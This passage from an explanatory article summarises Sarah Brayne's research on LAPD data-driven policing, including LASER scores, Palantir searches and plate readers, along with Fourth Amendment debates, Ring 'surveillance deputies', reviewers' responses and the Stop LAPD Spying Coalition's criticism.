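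In July the commission accepted the inspector general's advice not to install new plate readers or sign new contracts for them until the city had consulted the public and reassessed its suppliers. But in September it approved a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon, another supplier, as *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026) reported. The contract would equip more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras with plate readers. Department officials said they had strengthened the rules on keeping and sharing data.

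The commission also approved a three-month trial of cameras on streetlights, at no cost to the city. Rainey (2026) reported in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* that the city council voted 9–6 in October to veto the trial, one vote short of the ten it needed. The trial could then go ahead in the west San Fernando Valley, according to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026).

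The larger Axon contract also includes Draft One, an AI tool that writes a first draft of a police report from body-camera audio. The department plans to introduce it in stages starting in January 2027, with officers reviewing each draft. Software would then help write the records that police later search, which officers wrote themselves during Brayne's fieldwork.

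## "Predict and Surveil" and her public views since 2020

Brayne's 2017 article drew on fieldwork that ended in August 2015. She continued her research on the LAPD until 2018 for *Predict and Surveil* (Oxford University Press, 2020), as di Bella notes in *Book Review* (2020), so the book covers about five years. It also adds a history of police data, an account of how officers resist being tracked, a chapter on the law and an inventory of the department's data sources.

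Brayne traces today's weak outside oversight of police technology partly to reform campaigns of the early twentieth century. Reformers wanted to free police departments from corrupt city politicians and make policing more scientific, and they introduced pin maps, on which pushpins marked past crimes. Departments with more independence from politicians could also choose their own technology.

### How discretion moves

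In the book, Brayne argues that data-driven policing moves discretion to an earlier stage, when people choose what data to collect, on whom and for what purpose. She told Sándor (2021), in *I Warn Against Technological Utopianism*, that these choices are less visible and therefore often less accountable.

An officer who sees two friends jaywalking can ignore them, warn them or fill out a field interview card on one of them. If he fills out a card, he can also write down the other friend's name, as Brayne often saw officers do. One captain told her the goal was to get people "in the system", in case the data helped solve a later crime.

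The card then goes into the database and adds a point to the first man's LASER score. The friend may have no criminal record, but an officer searching Palantir can now find him and set an alert for changes to his profile. Brayne uses the term "secondary surveillance network" for people whom the police record only through their links to others.

Reshanov (2020) reports in *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing* that the department listed the twelve "worst" chronic offenders in a division each day. If the first man is on the list, patrol officers see that he ranks high, but not that a colleague once chose to write up his jaywalking. Under the narrower rule in the inspector general's audit, he would get no point, but both names would still be in the database.

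People also use discretion when they search the data. The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021) describes a demonstration in which a Palantir engineer searched 140 million records for a hypothetical man in a black four-door car. He narrowed the results to 2 million, then 160,000, then 13 people, partly by assuming that the car dated from 2002 to 2005 and that the man was heavy-set. Other assumptions could have produced other suspects. When Brayne asked what happened if the system identified the wrong person, the engineer said he did not know.

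These examples show that officers still use discretion, and a later study of predictive policing, *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing*, found the same. It is harder to say whether their discretion also becomes less accountable. Unlike an officer's hunch, a card or a database search leaves a record that someone could check. But according to a 2022 review by law professor Christopher Slobogin in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, nobody Brayne spoke to could name an audit of how police used Palantir.

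### Resistance in the police and the courts

The police union resisted location devices in patrol cars partly because officers knew that an organisation can collect data for one purpose and use them for another, which surveillance scholars call "function creep". Some officers also entered false information or tore the voice recorder antennae off their cars. Patrol officers resisted more than managers. Brayne sees this resistance as a labour dispute, in which employees object to being watched at work, but di Bella notes that Brayne saw no solidarity from officers with the people they watched.

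Brayne also points to gun owners, whose lobby has prevented a federal gun registry. Like the police union, and unlike most people on the LAPD's lists, they had enough political power to limit surveillance of themselves.

Brayne and Angèle Christin then asked whether people in the courts respond to predictive tools as the police do. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin 2020) compared fieldwork in a large urban police department and a medium-sized criminal court. The court used risk-assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date.

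In both places, supporters described the algorithms as more objective and efficient than human judgement. Police and legal professionals feared that the tools would devalue their skills and help managers watch them, and both groups responded by dragging their feet or obscuring the data. The main difference was that police officers were under more direct pressure to use the tools, while legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin attribute this to the police department's hierarchy and closer supervision, though they studied only one department and one court and could not rule out other causes.

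### The law on searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Police need reasonable suspicion to detain someone briefly, and they generally need probable cause, a higher standard, for an arrest or a full search. Courts usually apply these tests to a single event, such as a traffic stop. Brayne argues that they do not suit data collection that is "ongoing, cumulative, and sometimes suspicionless", a phrase the philosopher Rachel Ferguson quotes in *Big Brother Is Watching You*. For example, a plate reader may photograph a car a hundred times before anyone suspects its driver, and no officer has to justify any of the photographs.

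Brayne also criticises the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others, such as a bank or phone company. She considers it almost inapplicable to modern life because people can hardly communicate without giving data to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the doctrine by treating police access to more than six days of a phone's location records as a search. In *Bonus Episode 7* (2021) of the podcast Probable Causation, recorded that February, Brayne said the ruling might extend to plate readers and social media, but that it was unclear what lower courts would do.

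Some legal scholars, such as Orin Kerr, hope courts can adapt the Fourth Amendment case by case. Brayne worries that too few cases will reach the courts. Most defendants plead guilty without a trial, and police often use data only to find a suspect, before they gather the evidence for court. She said her findings horrify many defence lawyers because they had not known how their clients first came under suspicion.

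In his March 2021 review, *Nightmarish Implements*, Stephen Galoob develops two of Brayne's legal points. He imagines that the police know too little about a man to justify stopping him, and that a program then weighs everything they know and labels him suspicious. The police have learned nothing new, so they still should not stop him, but Galoob thinks a court would probably let them. He sees something similar in the LASER bulletins, although these stated that a listing could not be the sole basis for detaining anyone. His objection to scores that only combine known facts does not extend to searches that turn up something new, such as an outstanding warrant, as some of the Palantir searches in Brayne's fieldwork did.

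The other point concerns "parallel construction", in which police find a lawful justification after the fact for a stop or search. Ferguson writes that police have already learned to do this to hide their use of surveillance. Galoob, more cautiously, says Brayne shows that data gives police more opportunities to do it, but that further research is needed to establish whether they take them.

### Ordinary people who watch for the state

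*Surveillance deputies* (Brayne, Lageson and Levy, 2023) examines people who use their own time and money to carry out surveillance for the state. The Fourth Amendment restricts the state but not private citizens, so police can often get from a volunteer what they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

Their main example is Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera. Buyers automatically joined an app called Neighbors, which had more than 10 million users by 2020. More than 2,000 police departments received Ring footage. An officer could draw a box on a map, and the app would send a request for recordings to every Ring user in that area. Because owners shared their recordings voluntarily, the officer needed no warrant.

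Brayne and colleagues propose four hypotheses about when such surveillance spreads and what it does:

- It is more likely when the state and the citizen both benefit.
- Laws can entrench it, but it can also flourish where the law is unclear.
- Networked consumer technology spreads and intensifies it.
- It often reinforces inequality, although people can also use it to watch the state.

People have many motives for taking part. New York City pays people who film idling trucks a quarter of any fine, and one person earned $64,000 this way in 2021. People used a federal hotline for crimes linked to immigration to complain about ex-wives and business rivals. A different review in Jotwell discusses the Texas abortion law SB 8, which let private citizens sue at a time when the state itself could not enforce such a ban.

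In the article, Brayne and her colleagues illustrate a theory with examples and leave testing it to other researchers. They gathered the examples over several years from research, news reports, company materials and court records, but did not sample them systematically. The examples therefore show how varied the practice is but not how common it has become.

### Benefits, regulation and bans

Brayne gave several interviews about the book in 2020 and 2021, when protests after the police killing of George Floyd had made police reform a central issue in American politics. In an October 2020 interview with Reshanov, she warned against "techno-benevolence" and technological fixes for social problems. In April 2021 she told Sándor that the book warned against "technological utopianism", the belief that technology can solve intractable social problems. Her published views concern institutional uses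 of data, not AI risk more broadly.

She does not reject data altogether. In February 2021 she said on Probable Causation that better data might make officers rely less on stereotypes, because people use them most when they must decide quickly and with little information. But she had not seen this happen in the LAPD.

Brayne sees more promise in using data to send help instead of police. In Stats + Stories' 2020 podcast *Big Data Policing*, she said that on ride-alongs she saw officers answer many calls that she thought other services should handle. In February 2021 she proposed investing in alternatives to the police and using data to decide where to send them. According to Galoob, she also favours in the book measuring departments' success by whether they solve more of the most serious crimes and reduce racial inequality, rather than by counting arrests.

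In April 2021, Brayne told Sándor that data could also help outsiders "police the police" if they could audit the records that officers leave behind. Six months earlier, she had told Reshanov that she expected no meaningful change if only the police owned and could access the data. Palantir, for example, has access controls and logs that users cannot alter, but Brayne pointed out in February 2021 that these achieve nothing if the LAPD never uses them.

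In the same month, she said that the field was "like the Wild West", with no robust rules at the federal, state or local level. In the book, she proposes requiring police to provide an independent justification for new surveillance tools before using them widely. She also wants people to be able to see and contest the data that private companies hold about them.

Requiring police departments to justify tools before adopting them would change a lot. Brayne told Reshanov that when she began her fieldwork, departments usually adopted tools with no evidence that they worked. She cited to Sándor a 2014 survey of 200 police departments in which 38 percent of respondents already used predictive policing and 70 percent planned to use it by 2017.

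Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in June 2020 and Oakland in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. These bans go further than Brayne's proposals, which would allow police to use a tool that passed an independent test but could keep out one that nobody could show to work.

### Reviewers and defenders of data-driven policing

Reviewers mostly praised Brayne's access to the police. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at American University who also wrote a book on big data policing, told The Intercept in January 2021 that nobody else had seen the subject so closely and that probably nobody would again. Forrest Stuart, a sociologist at Stanford, valued the book for challenging the hope that a good enough program could make policing fair. Karolina La Fors, in a review also titled *Predict and surveil*, called the book a "convincing critique"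 of the risks of crime prediction.

The book has less on whether the tools reduce crime. Di Bella writes that Brayne avoids the question. Ferguson found that the book left her in "healthy ambivalence", because data could expose police abuse or clear an innocent person but could also deepen inequality. She adds that where crime fell after police adopted such tools, it had often been falling already.

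Brayne also met defenders of these tools inside the LAPD, including a captain who called the results "just math". She answers that a score can stand in for race while looking neutral, which critics call "tech washing". Another captain disagreed that police now monitor many people they have had no contact with. When she mentioned license plate readers, he called them an exception, but she thinks they are part of a wider trend.

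Brayne replies that the argument that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear assumes a state that makes no mistakes. On Probable Causation, she cited research that found Black Americans seven or eight times more likely than white Americans to be wrongly convicted of murder. Her reply explains why innocent people may fear being in a police database, but it doesn't establish how many wrongful convictions the databases cause.

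*Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and mHealth*, an article on preventing violence against children, argues that predictive tools could help overstretched police departments and that poor data in the past are not a reason to dismiss them. Brayne's fieldwork partly supports this, since she found some tools, such as plate readers, "plainly useful". But better data would leave open her question about who decides what police do with a prediction.

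Prediction does not always make policing more remote. In February 2021, Brayne said that data-driven policing was largely invisible and could erode a community's trust. But *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing* describes a predictive programme that involved neighbourhood officers and staff who work on crime prevention and victim protection. Its findings suggest that a forecast's effect on local contact depends on how police use it.

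Chohlas-Wood (2026) argues in the Vital City article *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* that AI could improve the city's justice system if the police department addresses serious risks. He had earlier helped develop Patternizr, an algorithm for the department. As of March 2025, the department's official position was that it had not permanently adopted any new AI system since Patternizr.

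Stanford Law School's *Reimagining Public Safety Research* (2024) proposes using AI to study body-camera footage, which police departments do not routinely review. The proposal is close to Brayne's idea of using data to police the police. The resistance she saw in Los Angeles suggests that officers might oppose this use of AI.

### The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group from the Skid Row neighbourhood, objects to the purpose of police surveillance as well as its methods. According to its *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities*, the group formed in 2011 to oppose a programme that let local police keep secret files on people for harmless behaviour, such as taking photographs in public. Hamid Khan, one of its leaders, told The Intercept that policing of nonwhite people is about causing harm, not public safety.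 On that view, more accurate data would only help police cause harm more efficiently.

In *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, published by the LPE Project, the coalition calls for abolishing the police and argues that reforms help them survive criticism. It cites an email that Andrew Guthrie Ferguson sent to an LAPD deputy chief a month after LASER ended, suggesting that "predictive policing 2.0" should focus more on police accountability. PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica and presented itself as a tool for accountability. The essay does not discuss Brayne, but its argument also applies to her hope of using data to police the police. Her demand for outside access to the data partly answers that argument, because a department that controls its own audit can use it as publicity.

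The coalition also says that nearly half the people LASER targeted were Black. In the inspector general's audit, the share was 31 percent. The two figures may cover different periods or groups, but the audit does not support the higher one. Even at 31 percent, Black people were heavily overrepresented, since they make up less than a tenth of the city's population.

Jamie Garcia, an organiser with the coalition, told The Intercept that Brayne's book had helped reveal what the LAPD was doing. Garcia then asked, "But then what?", and complained that academics discuss such findings among themselves instead of taking them to the community. Brayne replied that she hoped many kinds of people could use her work, and that "transparency is the first step towards accountability".

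The coalition's campaign partly supports her reply. The coalition used public records requests to obtain documents on the LAPD's data programmes and successfully pushed for the inspector general's audit. But disclosure alone did not end LASER. In the book, Brayne attributes the programme's end to "direct social organizing and action", not to technical faults in the scores.
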